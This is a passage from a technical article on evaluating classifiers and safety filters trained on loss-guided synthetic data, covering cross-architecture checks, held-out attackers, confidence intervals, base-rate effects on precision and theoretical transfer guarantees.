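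### Does another architecture benefit?

The third check is to train a different kind of classifier on the same data. A gain that appears only with the architecture that supplied the feedback is a bad result, because the guided examples may help only through quirks of that architecture.

Results can vary a lot between architectures. *Enhancing Fetal Plane Classification Accuracy with Data Augmentation Using Diffusion Models* (2025) compares classifiers trained on 30,000 synthetic ultrasound images, made with or without classifier guidance, which normally favours low loss:

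| Architecture | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| Swin-T | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| MedMamba | 84.1% | 87.5% |

Guidance appeared to raise accuracy by 2.7 points with DenseNet but to lower it by 3.4 with MedMamba, so testing only one classifier could have misled a researcher. After further training on 9,923 real images, removing the guidance changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.9 points. The paper suggests that the guiding classifier may have been poorly trained.

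The injury study found a similar reversal with unguided images. Training on images from the GPT model gave an unusually high macro-recall of 82.5% on severe bleeding with the first architecture, which used a frozen, pretrained image encoder. With the second architecture, the same images did 15.2 points worse than AugMix.

### Does the filter stop a new attacker?

For the last check, the company freezes its filters and tests them against attacks from people or an automated system that took no part in training. *TAP* (2026) warns that a model trained on one distribution of unsafe prompts may fail to refuse new styles of attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) also recommends testing a fixed defence against new attacks, because attackers adapt once they learn what it checks for.

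Suppose the generator used in training gets past the unguided filter in 20% of attempts and the guided filter in 5%. If new attackers succeed 15% of the time against both, the guided filter has only learned to recognise that generator's attacks. The filters should also have the same false-alarm rate, because a filter can stop more attacks by blocking more inputs overall.

### Forty-six unsafe requests

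All these comparisons depend on having enough test examples. For a measured recall of $\hat\theta$ on $n$ unsafe requests, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

Fence's off-topic test has 46 unsafe requests. With that many, the margin of error for a true recall of 70% is 13 percentage points either way, so the measured recall could easily be 60% or 80%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 unsafe requests.

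Even 13 points is approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a filter catches all 46 unsafe requests, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if its recall were certainly perfect. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 92% to 100%.

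Testing two filters on the same requests makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the unguided filter catches 32 of the 46 and the guided filter catches 35, a gain of 6.5 points. If the results came from separate tests of 46 requests, the margin on that gain would be about 18 points. Now suppose both filters saw the same requests, and the guided filter caught five that the other missed but missed two that the other caught. The margin would then be about 11 points, which is still too wide to show a gain.

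The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. Forty-six rewordings of ten attacks contain less information than 46 separate attacks. Running more seeds doesn't fix this, because every seed is tested on the same requests.

### One harmful request in a thousand

Many tests contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but real traffic doesn't. Precision depends on recall $R$, the false-alarm rate $\text{FPR}$ and the share $r$ of requests that are harmful, as *PhreshPhish* (2025) sets out for phishing websites:

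$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + \text{FPR}\,(1-r)}$$

If a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, then on a test with 500 of each it makes 450 correct blocks and five false alarms, a precision of 98.9%. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests contain 100 harmful ones. The filter catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 999 harmless requests, so its precision is 8.3%. Ho and colleagues use the same figures for deepfake fraud and find that precision falls to 0.9% when one interaction in ten thousand is an attack.

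Such low rates are realistic. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A false-alarm rate near 1% is also realistic. The safety classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) averaged under 1.5% over seven collections of harmless prompts, but its rate ranged from zero on programming prompts to between 3% and 6% on a collection of general instructions.

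A balanced test can also make guided data look better than they are. Suppose guidance raises the filter's recall from 90% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on the balanced test rises from 94.5% to 96.75%. In 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are harmful, the new filter catches five more harmful ones and wrongly blocks about 500 more harmless ones.

The company therefore needs a large sample of ordinary traffic and a set of harmful requests. With 1,000 harmless requests, a measured false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. If recall is 90% and one request in a thousand is harmful, precision could then be anywhere from about 5% to 19%.

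### When training on synthetic data provably works

Theory can show when success on synthetic data carries over to real data. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) study a two-label classifier trained only on synthetic examples. They assume that each input has the same label probabilities in the real and synthetic data, which rules out systematic label flips.

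Their positive result requires the generator to cover everything that occurs in real data. If the ratio of real to synthetic probability density is bounded, then with high probability the classifier's error on real data exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of synthetic examples, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best available model is from the true label probabilities, and $C$ depends on the complexity of the model class and the required confidence. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples. Under a weaker condition, in which the ratio is unbounded but its average square is finite, it takes 256 times as many.

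Loss guidance affects this ratio. If a guided generator writes ordinary harmless requests at a tenth of their real frequency, the ratio for those requests is 10. Adding real data limits the ratio, which can't exceed 5 anywhere if a fifth of the examples are fresh draws from real traffic. The theorem also assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, but a guided generator changes as the classifier does.

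The guarantee fails if real data include cases that the generator never produces. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model class then contains a classifier that is nearly optimal on synthetic data and nearly as bad as possible on the missing cases. Neither more synthetic data nor a small Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions can rule out such a classifier.

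A limit on how quickly predictions can change restores a guarantee. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's log-odds, with slope at most $L$, and $f^*(x)$ the true log-odds, with slope at most $L^*$. Both are positive for one label and negative for the other. If the classifier agrees with the best possible one on a synthetic example $x$, the two also agree on every input within a distance of

$$\min\left(\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right)$$

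The classifier's extra error on real data is then at most the share of real examples outside all these neighbourhoods. The proof also assumes that both labels are always possible. With log-odds of 2 and a maximum slope of 4 in both cases, the neighbourhood's radius is 0.5. Borderline examples have log-odds near zero, so their neighbourhoods are tiny. A dataset of only hard examples therefore gets a weaker guarantee than one that also includes easy ones.

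To see which case applies in practice, Odunlami and colleagues had four modern image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. A neural network could tell the real and generated images apart almost perfectly, which suggests that the generators miss much of the real distribution. The researchers also built a classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones, but only by training it on real images with inverted labels.

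Across 90 architectures trained only on synthetic images, those with lower error on synthetic test images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For one generator, the synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in real error. But these generators received no feedback from the classifiers. Loss guidance is designed to make the synthetic examples harder, so error on them can rise while error on real data falls. One can therefore tell whether the classifier has improved only by using a real test set.
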